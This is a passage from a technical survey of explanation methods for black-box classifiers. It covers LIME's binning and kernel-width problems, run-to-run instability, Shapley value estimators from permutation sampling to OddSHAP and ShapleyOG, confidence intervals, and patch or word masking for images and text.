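where the other features vary at random. This explains why LIME gets a non-zero answer from a function whose gradient is zero. Take a classifier that approves anyone who earns more than 30,000, with the income bins above. The output is 0 in the two lower bins and 1 in the two upper ones. For the applicant on 42,000, the coefficient is 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the lender lowered the threshold to 20,000, it would drop to 1/3. So the coefficient measures how unusual the applicant's output is among the bins, and the threshold enters only through the number of bins on each side of it.

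The coefficient does not depend on the applicant's distance from the threshold. An applicant on 31,000, who is close to rejection, gets the same 2/3 as one on 49,000. Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that any two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The problem is worse if the threshold is 40,000, in the middle of the third bin, because an approved applicant on 42,000 and a rejected one on 38,000 then get the same coefficient. About half the copies in that bin are approvals, so the coefficient is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for both. Two applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations even if the classifier treats them alike.

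For any classifier, LIME gives a feature that the classifier ignores a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. For a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own. The constant of proportionality is the gap between the feature's average value in the input's bin and its average over the other bins. That gap can vanish for an input in the middle of the range, so LIME can miss a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a ten-feature linear model on evenly spread data, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five bins, the input fell in the central bin on every feature, and all ten coefficients dropped to about zero.

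LIME can give misleading coefficients for trees and forests, which divide the input space into boxes and give each box a constant output. Its coefficient for a feature compares the boxes that share the input's bin on that feature with all the other boxes. The more features on which a box falls in a different bin from the input, the less weight it gets, regardless of how far apart the bins are. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a surface with a single bump and explained a point far from it, where the tree's output was flat. One of the two features still got a large positive coefficient because the point and the bump fell in the same bin on that feature. Similarly, suppose a lending classifier favours incomes of 30,000 to 50,000 only when debts are small. LIME would give income a positive coefficient for an applicant with such an income and enormous debts, though no change of income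 would help. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this problem to be less visible with many features, where such alignments are rarer, and they suggest a kernel that uses the actual distances.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to a related effect. They use a function that switches between two linear formulas depending on the sign of one feature. When that feature is negative, the function uses only the first formula, but LIME also gives weight to the features of the second because many of the copies land on the positive side. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a basic failure because those features play no part in the prediction, and the effect remains even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. Their objection seems right for a method advertised as local. It matters less if the user wants to know how the classifier treats a broad range of applicants,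 which is closer to what the default kernel shows.

The package can also use the numerical values directly instead of binning them. The coefficients are then slopes, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that a version of this fit agrees on average with a smoothed gradient.

### Choosing a kernel width

The width cancels out of Garreau and von Luxburg's formula when the function is a sum of separate effects, one per feature. It matters when features interact, as they do in the loan example, and it can reverse a conclusion. On a kernel regression model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that was negative at some widths and positive at others, so a user would read that feature as counting against the wine or in its favour depending on the width.

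They advise a wide kernel, partly because the coefficients in their experiments shrank to zero as the width approached zero. They attribute this to the formula, but that conflicts with their own result that the width has no effect on the explanation of a linear model. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) explain the shrinkage better in *OptiLIME*. With a narrow kernel, nearly every copy has a tiny weight, so the ridge penalty outweighs the errors and shrinks the coefficients to zero. Ridge regression is useful for noisy data, but a classifier's outputs contain no noise, so Visani and colleagues recommend removing the penalty.

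Visani and colleagues also measured the effect of widening the kernel on a curve with one input. As the width grew, $R^2$ fell because a straight line fits a long stretch of a curve worse than a short one, but repeated runs agreed better because spread-out points determine a slope more precisely. Their tool takes a target $R^2$ from the user, such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. They tried it on a boosted-tree model of mortality with 79 features. Another year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for a person of 65 but only 0.79 for a person of 49, the kind of difference local methods are meant to find. The search tries dozens of widths, but it need not multiply the number of queries, because the width changes only the weights and the same copies can be reused.

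A target of 0.9 is still a subjective choice. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width. In its simulation, narrow kernels recovered the known structure more clearly, which is in tension with the advice to use wide ones. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the usual practice as trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense. This is a poor safeguard, because an explanation that looks wrong may correctly describe a badly behaved classifier.

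### Different answers from the same query

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (*S-LIME*, 2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 copies and selected five features, but only three features appeared in every run.

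They then measured the agreement between pairs of runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs, it averaged 0.61 for the top feature and 1.0 for the top two, because every run found the same two leading features but their order varied. Agreement fell to 0.59 for the full list of five.

S-LIME, their remedy, uses the data to determine the number of copies. LIME's lasso step adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the model has not yet explained. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether its lead over the runner-up is large enough to hold in a fresh sample. If it isn't, S-LIME calculates how many copies it would need to distinguish the two, draws them, and starts again. With a limit of 10,000 copies, agreement on the tumour example rose to 1.0 for the top four features and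 0.85 for all five. The remaining disagreement involved two features with nearly equal effects, and a higher limit would make the choice between them more consistent.

Larger inputs need far more queries. Zhou and colleagues also explained a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from 24 time steps of 25 hospital measurements, or 600 inputs. For two patients, repeated runs of ordinary LIME agreed on the top feature with an index of only 0.37 and 0.31. S-LIME raised both to 1.0, but it was allowed up to 100,000 copies per explanation, which would be too expensive on most paid interfaces. They also warn that even a stable linear model with a few features may approximate such a network poorly.

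The kernel width also affects how many samples LIME needs. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is enough for a LIME explanation to be close to its long-run value, and that number contains the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this factor by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the real requirement may be much smaller. The number grows because LIME draws copies from all over the data, and a narrow kernel gives most of them almost no weight. Drawing the copies close to the input wastes fewer queries, and the lime package has an option, off by default, that centres them on the input.

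Other researchers remove the randomness instead. One variant replaces the random copies with existing records from the training data, which makes every run identical, but Visani and colleagues caution that it may approximate the classifier badly where records are sparse. The easiest fix is to set the package's random seed. This makes the explanation repeatable, but another seed would still give a different ranking, and the user no longer sees that variation.

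### Testing the fit where it matters

An explanation can be stable and still fit badly, even near the input when its average fit is good. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this on the "two moons" problem, where the classes form two interlocking crescents. Burger generated 2,000 points, trained a small neural network on them, and picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger then drew 3,000 random points around each one to fit a logistic regression and another 4,500 to test it.

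The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the location being explained. That inner region contained 4.3% of the test points, so it barely affected the overall average. At the location itself, the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. The result hardly changed when Burger fitted the regression to the network's probabilities instead of its hard labels.

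To judge whether such errors are large, Burger defines a Target-Model Skill score. With $D$ for the average squared disagreement with the classifier $f$, it compares the surrogate $g$ with a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the reference. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output over the fitting points, which makes the score similar to $R^2$ on new data. The score averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 in the inner region, so the explanation was only modestly better than the constant close to the input.

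This test is hard because all 50 locations lay on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output changes fastest, and because the regression, unlike LIME, gave nearby points no extra weight. The pattern also doesn't hold in the loan example, where the average squared error is 0.0625 over all eight masks but 0.047 over the four that remove at most one feature. But an $R^2$ computed over the whole sample cannot distinguish the two situations, and people often want explanations for boundary cases.

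Burger's second experiment measured how many of the copies fell in regions where the data are very sparse. When two features had a correlation of 0.95, adding moderate independent noise to each put 38% of the copies in such regions, compared with 1% for noise with the same correlation as the data. For two measurements of breast tumours with a correlation of almost 1, the figures were 66% and 12%. For a weakly correlated pair, the choice of noise made no difference.

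Noise that preserved the correlations between features still produced impossible copies. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 copies with Gaussian noise and counted those that broke a physical constraint, such as by having a negative capital gain. With independent noise, 72.9% of copies broke at least one constraint, compared with 73.2% with correlated noise. The rates are high because, for someone with no capital gains or losses, symmetric noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three copies out of four.

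LIME's own sampler broke a constraint in only 0.2% of copies, but Burger tested it on easier features. These were age, working hours and four categorical features, without capital gains or losses, which a sampler can make negative. Another 4.5% of copies broke the dataset's rules for including a record, for example by having an age of 16 or less, and nearly all copies had fractional values where the records have whole numbers.

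Burger's third experiment tested how much the choice of copies changes the explanation, using a random forest of 100 trees trained on the same six features. For each of 250 people, Burger built a reference explanation from 1,500 copies drawn from the 150 most similar training records. Burger then refitted the explanation with copies made in other ways, such as shuffling a column, which keeps its values but breaks its relation to the other columns. Every version used LIME's weighting and ridge regression with the bins switched off, and Burger scored each on the 50 most similar people in the held-out data.

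| Source of the copies | Top feature differs from reference | Squared disagreement with the forest | Copies flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Same records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
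| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

The second row is the baseline, where drawing a new sample changed the top feature for 8% of people. Shuffling every column raised this to 20% but left the fit almost as good. Two linear models can therefore match a classifier about equally well and still disagree about which feature matters most, so a good fit does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

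The 90% for LIME's own sampler is the most worrying number in the table and the hardest to interpret. Burger cautions that this comparison changes several things at once, since the sampler draws from the whole training population instead of similar people, spreads its numerical values over a different range, and ignores the relations between features. The experiment cannot separate these causes. The reference explanation is also not known to be correct, so a different top feature is not necessarily wrong. The scoring favoured the reference too, because the test cases were similar real people, like its copies. Even so, the shuffled versions suggest that broken correlations account for little of the 90%, so the much wider neighbourhood is the more likely cause.

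## How are Shapley values computed from queries alone?

LIME's coefficients depend on a chosen kernel width, and for the loan applicant, the credit for a steady income can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 depending on that width. The Shapley value requires no such choice, because once the removal rule determines the output for every coalition, four axioms allow only one attribution. But the exact calculation uses every coalition, so with more than a few features the value has to be estimated.

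### Averaging over every order

Suppose all of the applicant's features are removed and then added back one at a time, and each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders. The loan classifier has three features and therefore six orders:

| Order of arrival | No recent default | Steady income | Low debt |
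|---|---|---|---|
| Default, income, debt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Default, debt, income | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Income, default, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, debt, default | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, default, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, income, default | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Many orders put the same coalition in front of a feature, so grouping them gives a formula over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

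Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The formula averages the feature's contribution over all coalitions of each size, then averages the results across sizes. Adding a steady income changes the output only when the coalition contains only a clean default history, which is one of the two coalitions of size 1. Its average contributions for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 0, 1/2 and 0, and its Shapley value is their mean, 1/6.

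Efficiency, the first of the four axioms, requires the attributions to add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the applicant's output minus the output with everything removed. Under marginal removal, this difference is the applicant's score minus the average score in the background data. The equally weighted LIME fit breaks this axiom because its coefficients add up to 1.25 instead of 1. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that have the same effect on every coalition, as steady income and low debt do here.

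The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes a coalition's value. Under marginal removal, this includes every feature the classifier ignores, but under conditional removal an ignored feature can get a nonzero value, as the postcode flag does. By linearity, if a forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, the forest's attributions are the averages of the trees' attributions. Applying a cut-off to a score is not linear, so the Shapley values of the score do not determine those of the label "approve".

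Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different axioms, replacing linearity with consistency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution must not fall.

### Why exact values are rarely affordable

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, so an exact explanation with 20 features and 100 background rows takes over 100 million queries. Research papers usually state a budget in coalitions, so a user who pays per query has to multiply the budget by the number of background rows to get the number of queries.

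Permutation sampling is the most direct way to evaluate fewer coalitions. It draws a random order, adds the features back in that order, records how much each one changes the output, and repeats. The average of a feature's recorded changes estimates its Shapley value. Within each order, the changes add up to the difference in output between the full and empty coalitions, so efficiency holds exactly even after a single order. The values of those two coalitions can be reused for every order, so each new order needs $d-1$ more coalitions.

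The error shrinks slowly as more orders are sampled. For the loan applicant, one random order gives the clean default history a credit of 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.47. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.047. A 95% margin of error of 0.01 would take about 8,500 orders, even though the classifier has only eight possible inputs. Enumeration is better here and for any classifier whose $2^d$ coalitions fit the budget.

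According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), permutation sampling works well for small or nearly linear models. But regression gave much more accurate estimates on a dense decision tree with 10 features and on a sparse tree that used 3 of 100 features.

### KernelSHAP as a regression with fixed ends

In permutation sampling, each coalition's value enters the contributions of at most two features, the last one to arrive and the next one. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method, uses every value to estimate all features together. Like LIME, it fits a linear function of the mask by weighted least squares, but with different weights:

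$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in D}\beta_i = v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

The formula for $\mu$ divides by zero at the empty and full coalitions. Their weights are therefore infinite, which forces the linear function to fit exactly when every feature is absent and when every feature is present. If the sum includes all the other coalitions, the coefficients equal the Shapley values, however badly the function fits on those coalitions.

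With three features, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/3, so the regression differs from the equally weighted LIME fit only in its two constraints. By symmetry, income and debt get the same coefficient $t$, which leaves $1-2t$ for default history. The total squared error is $(1-2t)^2+8t^2$, which is smallest at $t=1/6$, so the regression returns 2/3 for default history and 1/6 each for income and debt. The constraints make the attributions add up to 1, but the total squared error is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for LIME.

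With more features, the weights become very unequal. For $d=20$, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.05 and a coalition of ten has weight of about $10^{-6}$. The kernel is also symmetric, so nearly empty coalitions count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME's kernel gives nearly empty coalitions the least weight.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\mu$ and solves the regression on the sample. The resulting estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the exact values as the sample grows. Whether it is also unbiased, meaning correct on average at every sample size, was unclear. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derived a provably unbiased version by replacing a matrix estimated from the sample with its exact value. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census income data. Almost all of the error in both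 was variance, and the original's bias was negligible. The unbiased version needed about 30 times as many coalitions to reach a given accuracy on this dataset, so they recommend the original.

### Sampling coalitions in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which adds the complement of each sampled coalition to the sample. The complement keeps exactly the features that the coalition removes. On four datasets, pairing reduced the number of coalitions KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. The factor ranged from 2.5 for a logistic regression on gene activity to 14 for boosted trees on German credit data.

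A general explanation came in 2026. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split the value function into two parts, with $S^c$ for the complement of $S$:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The function $v$ is the sum of an odd part and an even part. Replacing a coalition with its complement changes the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

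The Shapley value of feature $i$ averages the change in value when $i$ joins, over all orders in which the features can arrive. If $i$ joins coalition $S$ in one order, then in the reverse order it joins $T$, the set of features that came after it in the original order. The complement of $T\cup\{i\}$ is $S$, and the complement of $T$ is $S\cup\{i\}$. An even function has the same value on a coalition and its complement, so in the reverse order it changes by $v_{\text{even}}(S)-v_{\text{even}}(S\cup\{i\})$, which is minus its change in the original order. Every order has a reverse, so these changes cancel and the even part contributes zero to the average.

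The loan classifier has four pairs of complementary coalitions. The output differs by 1 in three of them: all three features versus none, default history and debt versus income, and default history and income versus debt. It does not differ in the fourth, default history versus income and debt, because the classifier rejects both. These four differences determine all three Shapley values. A lender that approved anyone with either no recent default or both of the other features would produce the same differences, and so the same attributions.

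In an unpaired random sample, the even part does not cancel and adds noise to the estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing splits the least-squares problem into separate odd and even problems, so the even part no longer affects the estimates. *Adalina* (2026) also shows that paired sampling amounts to approximating the odd part when the sampling probabilities for complementary sizes are equal. With pairing, $m$ coalitions provide only $m/2$ independent draws, and Fumagalli and colleagues point out that pairing does not guarantee a net gain. In their experiments, though, unpaired sampling was always worse.

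### Which coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression, which is a plausible choice but has no special justification. Statisticians have a better measure of how much a least-squares solution depends on one row of data, called the row's leverage score. Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole table of data, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proved that for this regression the score of a coalition is simply

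$$\ell(S)=\binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

A coalition's score is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so the scores for each size add up to the same total. The LeverageSHAP method therefore picks a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, coalitions that keep only one feature or remove only one make up 30% of KernelSHAP's sample but about 11% of LeverageSHAP's. The regression then reweights the sampled rows so that it still estimates the same solution.

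Musco and Witter proved that the regression's error comes close to its minimum if the number of coalitions grows slightly faster than $d$. The error in the Shapley values also depends on how far the value function is from linear, so strong interactions between features make the estimates worse. Their experiments confirm this for all the regression methods they tried. They note that later work proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

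On eight datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software, which already uses pairs. Errors were largest on the Communities dataset. With ten coalitions per feature, the squared error there was 11.8% of the squared size of the true values for plain KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the optimized version and 1.4% for LeverageSHAP. Pairing alone reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size, so it mattered more than the leverage scores did.

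Drawing coalitions without repetition also helps when $d$ is small, because $2^d$ different coalitions give exact values. A sampler that allows repeats can still be inaccurate after $2^d$ draws.

### Replacing the linear fit with trees

A linear function describes most classifiers only crudely. One can instead fit a more flexible model, called a proxy, to the sampled pairs of mask and value, and then compute the proxy's Shapley values. Boosted trees are a popular choice because fast algorithms compute their Shapley values exactly.

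The proxy's Shapley values can differ from the classifier's. Suppose the proxy for the loan classifier is a tree with a single split. The best split is on default history, where the average output is 3/4 with a clean history and 0 without, so the proxy is $\hat v(S)=3/4$ if $S$ contains default history and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values are 3/4, 0 and 0. This fit already uses all eight coalitions, so more queries cannot improve it. An ordinary tree fit does not guarantee that its error has Shapley values of zero. KernelSHAP's weights and constraints do guarantee this, even though its linear function also fits badly.

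Linearity provides the remedy, because the classifier's Shapley values are the proxy's plus those of the residual, the part the proxy gets wrong:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v)$$

In the loan example, the residual has Shapley values of −1/12, 1/6 and 1/6, and adding these to 3/4, 0 and 0 gives the correct 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) turned this idea into a method called RegressionMSR. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, a simple estimator that subtracts a weighted average over the coalitions without a feature from a weighted average over the coalitions with it. Each sampled coalition counts towards every feature, but the variance grows with the square of the values being averaged, so a classifier whose score hardly moves from 0.9 gets noisy attributions. RegressionMSR applies the estimator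 to the residuals instead, which are small when the proxy explains most of the score, and this reduces the noise.

The corrected estimate is consistent. It is also unbiased if the residual is estimated on coalitions that the proxy was not trained on (cross-fitting). The correction helps mainly when there are many samples. According to the same paper, an uncorrected tree proxy is more accurate than KernelSHAP when the budget is at most five coalitions per feature, but less accurate at moderate and larger budgets.

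### OddSHAP and its benchmark

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on their result about complements, uses a tree proxy only to choose which interaction terms to include in a regression. It fits boosted trees to a paired sample, adds the most important interaction terms from the trees to the linear function, and then solves the constrained least-squares problem. This keeps the estimate consistent, unlike one taken from an uncorrected proxy.

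Each term corresponds to a group of features $T$. For a coalition $S$, its value is $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, which is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. For a group of two, the term is 1 when the coalition has both or neither, so replacing the coalition with its complement changes nothing. The same is true of every group of even size, so these can be discarded, leaving only groups of odd size. With 79 features, there are 79,079 groups of three, so the method needs the trees to select a few hundred. By default, it allows one regression term for every ten coalitions. If the budget is below ten coalitions per feature, it returns the tree proxy's values uncorrected, including the proxy's bias.

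The benchmark covers explanations of 30 predictions for each of eight models. One is a boosted-tree classifier trained on 79 features from NHANES, a US health survey. For this model, each estimator could use 5,864 of the roughly $6\times10^{23}$ coalitions. With 50 background rows per coalition, that is about 293,000 queries per explanation.

| Estimator | Mean squared error on NHANES | Square root of the error |
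|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.0035 | 0.059 |
| Tree proxy without correction | 0.00070 | 0.026 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.00062 | 0.025 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.00024 | 0.015 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000058 | 0.008 |

Permutation sampling gets only 75 orders from this budget. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so it would need about 60 times as many coalitions to match OddSHAP. The uncorrected proxy did slightly worse than LeverageSHAP's plain linear regression, and the correction cut the proxy's error by about two-thirds.

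OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four problems with 60 or more features and the second lowest on the four smaller ones. RegressionMSR had the lowest error on the two neural networks, a language model with 14 tokens and an image model with 16 patches. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the budget, which starts to matter when queries are fast.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend the combination of proxy and correction to interaction values, which measure the joint effect of a group of features. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than earlier interaction estimators across 54 datasets. The residual correction reliably improved estimates for single features, but its variance can grow like $d^{\,k-1}$ for groups of $k$ features, and with many features it often made the estimates worse. They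 recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features or for budgets far above $d^{\,k-1}$. Tuning the proxy's settings also lowered the error substantially, but it is slow.

They caution that most tabular benchmarks explain boosted-tree models, which may favour a proxy made of trees. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers and graph neural networks, so the concern does not undo their result. It does affect the NHANES figures, where both the classifier and the proxy were boosted trees. OddSHAP's error there was about a tenth of LeverageSHAP's, compared with 60% of it on the language model and 37% on the image model. But the neural networks also had far fewer features, so the benchmark does not show whether the larger gain on NHANES came from the match between trees or the number of features. Someone who knows nothing about the model behind an interface should expect a smaller gain than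 the NHANES numbers suggest.

### Choosing the next coalition from earlier answers

All the estimators so far choose their coalitions before seeing any output, and they distinguish coalitions by size alone. If only five of 79 features matter, they still use queries on the other 74. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli et al., 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on earlier results. It models the value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every coalition. It then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, and updates the model. With budgets of up to 512 coalitions, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall on 15 problems, and a competitor beat it only over short ranges of budgets. But one run with 2,048 coalitions could take 23 hours of computing in addition to the queries.

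Its successor, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), removes most of this overhead. It models only the odd part of the value function, which halves the data to process, and refits the model only when the number of coalitions reaches a power of two. On a crime dataset with 101 features, this reduced the overhead for 2,048 coalitions from 18 hours to less than a minute, with similar accuracy. Averaged over 14 problems, ShapleyOG had a lower error than OddSHAP and every other non-adaptive method at each budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions. It sometimes needed about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

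Whether to use ShapleyOG depends on how long each coalition takes to evaluate. At 0.01 seconds per coalition, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. From 0.1 seconds, ShapleyOG was faster, even including its overhead. Paid interfaces and large models easily take longer than that, especially when each coalition requires dozens of background rows. On a few problems with at most 20 features, the non-adaptive methods still did better, and the reason is unclear.

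### What TreeSHAP can do with the tree in hand

The exact values in these benchmarks mostly came from TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms that use the splits and leaves of a tree. The loan classifier helps show why this takes so much less computation. It can be written as a tree that first tests default history, then income, and then, if income is not steady, debt. Two leaves correspond to approval. When we start with an applicant who has none of the features and add those in a coalition, the applicant reaches the first leaf if the coalition contains default history and income, and the second if it contains default history and debt but not income.

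For a leaf that requires $r$ features and excludes $q$ others, counting orders gives a simple rule. A required feature earns credit if it arrives last among the required ones and before all the excluded ones. An excluded feature takes credit away if it arrives first among the excluded ones, after all the required ones. Per unit of output, the shares are

$$\frac{(r-1)!\,q!}{(r+q)!}\ \text{ for a required feature},\qquad -\frac{r!\,(q-1)!}{(r+q)!}\ \text{ for an excluded one}$$

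The first leaf gives 1/2 each to default history and income. The second gives 1/6 each to default history and debt and −1/3 to income. The totals are again 2/3 for default history and 1/6 each for income and debt, this time without enumerating coalitions. For a forest, the calculation adds up the contributions from the leaves of all the trees and averages over the background rows, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the forest instead of with $2^d$. This version of TreeSHAP matches marginal removal.

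None of this works through an interface that returns only outputs. Other kinds of known structure permit similar shortcuts. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagram of causes and effects to group coalitions that must have equal values, so each group needs only one evaluation. The number of groups ranges from about $d$ to $2^d$, depending on the diagram. However, do-Shapley values measure something different, namely the effects of changing the features in the world that the diagram describes.

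### Reporting an estimate with its error

Because the sampling is random, every estimated Shapley value should come with a confidence interval. The interval is easy to compute for permutation sampling because the orders are independent. Suppose that in 100 random orders for the loan applicant, the decisive feature was default history 65 times, income 18 times and debt 17 times. The standard error of each feature's estimate is the standard deviation of its contributions divided by $\sqrt{100}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

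| Feature | Estimate | 95% interval | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent default | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Steady income | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Low debt | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.17 |

A bare ranking would place income above debt. The intervals show that 100 orders provide no basis for that.

KernelSHAP's coefficients come from one joint regression, so there are no separate orders to compare. Covert and Lee observed empirically that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions $n$, and they proved this for their unbiased version. To estimate the variance, they divide the sample into batches of $m$ coalitions, compute the Shapley values separately for each batch, and measure their variance across batches. Multiplying by $m/n$ gives the approximate variance of the full estimate. *SHAP@k* (2023), on finding the $k$ most important features, notes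 that confidence intervals also help detect when the estimates have converged.

Covert and Lee's stopping rule divides the largest standard error by the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values, and stops sampling when the ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The ratio can also be used to forecast how many coalitions are needed. If 1,000 coalitions give a standard error of 0.02 and a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 0.04, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 16 times as many coalitions, or 16,000. In their tests, these forecasts were somewhat too high early on and became more accurate as sampling continued. The Gaussian process models in ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG give a variance for each Shapley value, but intervals based on it are reliable only to the extent that the Gaussian process describes the classifier accurately.

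These intervals cover the error from sampling coalitions, but marginal removal adds a second error. If the background data are 50 rows drawn from a larger population, the value function is itself an estimate. For a classifier that approves half of all applicants, the average label over 50 rows has a standard error of 0.07, nearly ten times OddSHAP's typical error on NHANES. The benchmark does not measure this error because it computes the exact values from the same 50 rows. Permutation sampling can cover both errors by drawing a new background row for every order, which takes $d+1$ queries per order. The spread between orders then also reflects the choice of rows.

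More queries reduce sampling error, but the Shapley values still depend on the removal rule. For the applicant with two flags that always agree, sampling converges to (1/2, 0) under marginal removal and to (1/4, 1/4) under conditional removal, and in both cases the intervals shrink towards zero width. Musco and Witter state that their guarantees apply once the value function is fixed, however it was chosen. A usable report therefore states the removal rule and the background data next to the interval, for example "0.65, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.74, 100 random orders, removed features set to 0".

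## How are images and text explained by masking?

Shapley estimators need several coalitions per feature, and a 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 pixels. At ten coalitions per pixel, one explanation would take about half a million queries, even with a single fixed replacement colour. Long documents have the same problem with tokens. Methods for images and text therefore mask larger pieces, such as square patches or whole words, and attribute the output to those pieces.

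### Choosing the pieces

Masking single pixels takes more computation than masking larger regions, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that slight changes to independently chosen pixels can also cause large swings in a network's score. A 7×7 grid divides the photograph into 49 patches of 1,024 pixels each. LIME usually divides images into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour that follow visible edges. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions that affect the classifier's output, although a grid can fail to match them just as easily.

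An attribution cannot distinguish between things inside the same piece. If a patch contains a dog's ear and part of a sofa, both get the same number. Merging features can also change the credit given to features outside the merged group. Suppose the loan classifier's explanation treats steady income and low debt as one feature, "finances". Approval now requires both default history and finances, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the same classifier, applicant and removal rule but three separate features, default history got 2/3 and the other two got 1/3 between them.

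Text divides into pieces more naturally than images do, but the pieces can still be tokens, words or sentences. The software library described in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) can attribute outputs to any of the three. It uses words by default because tokens are often fragments that mean little to a reader. Sentences need fewer queries, but a single score for "The film was long but never dull" cannot show which half of the sentence affected the classifier.

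### Covering an image at random

Occlusion with a sliding square is leave-one-out for images. Petsiuk and colleagues tested a 64×64 square that moves eight pixels at a time, which makes 441 positions if the square stays inside the image. Like leave-one-out on the loan classifier, occlusion can fail to detect that a cat's eyes matter if either one is enough for the label "cat".

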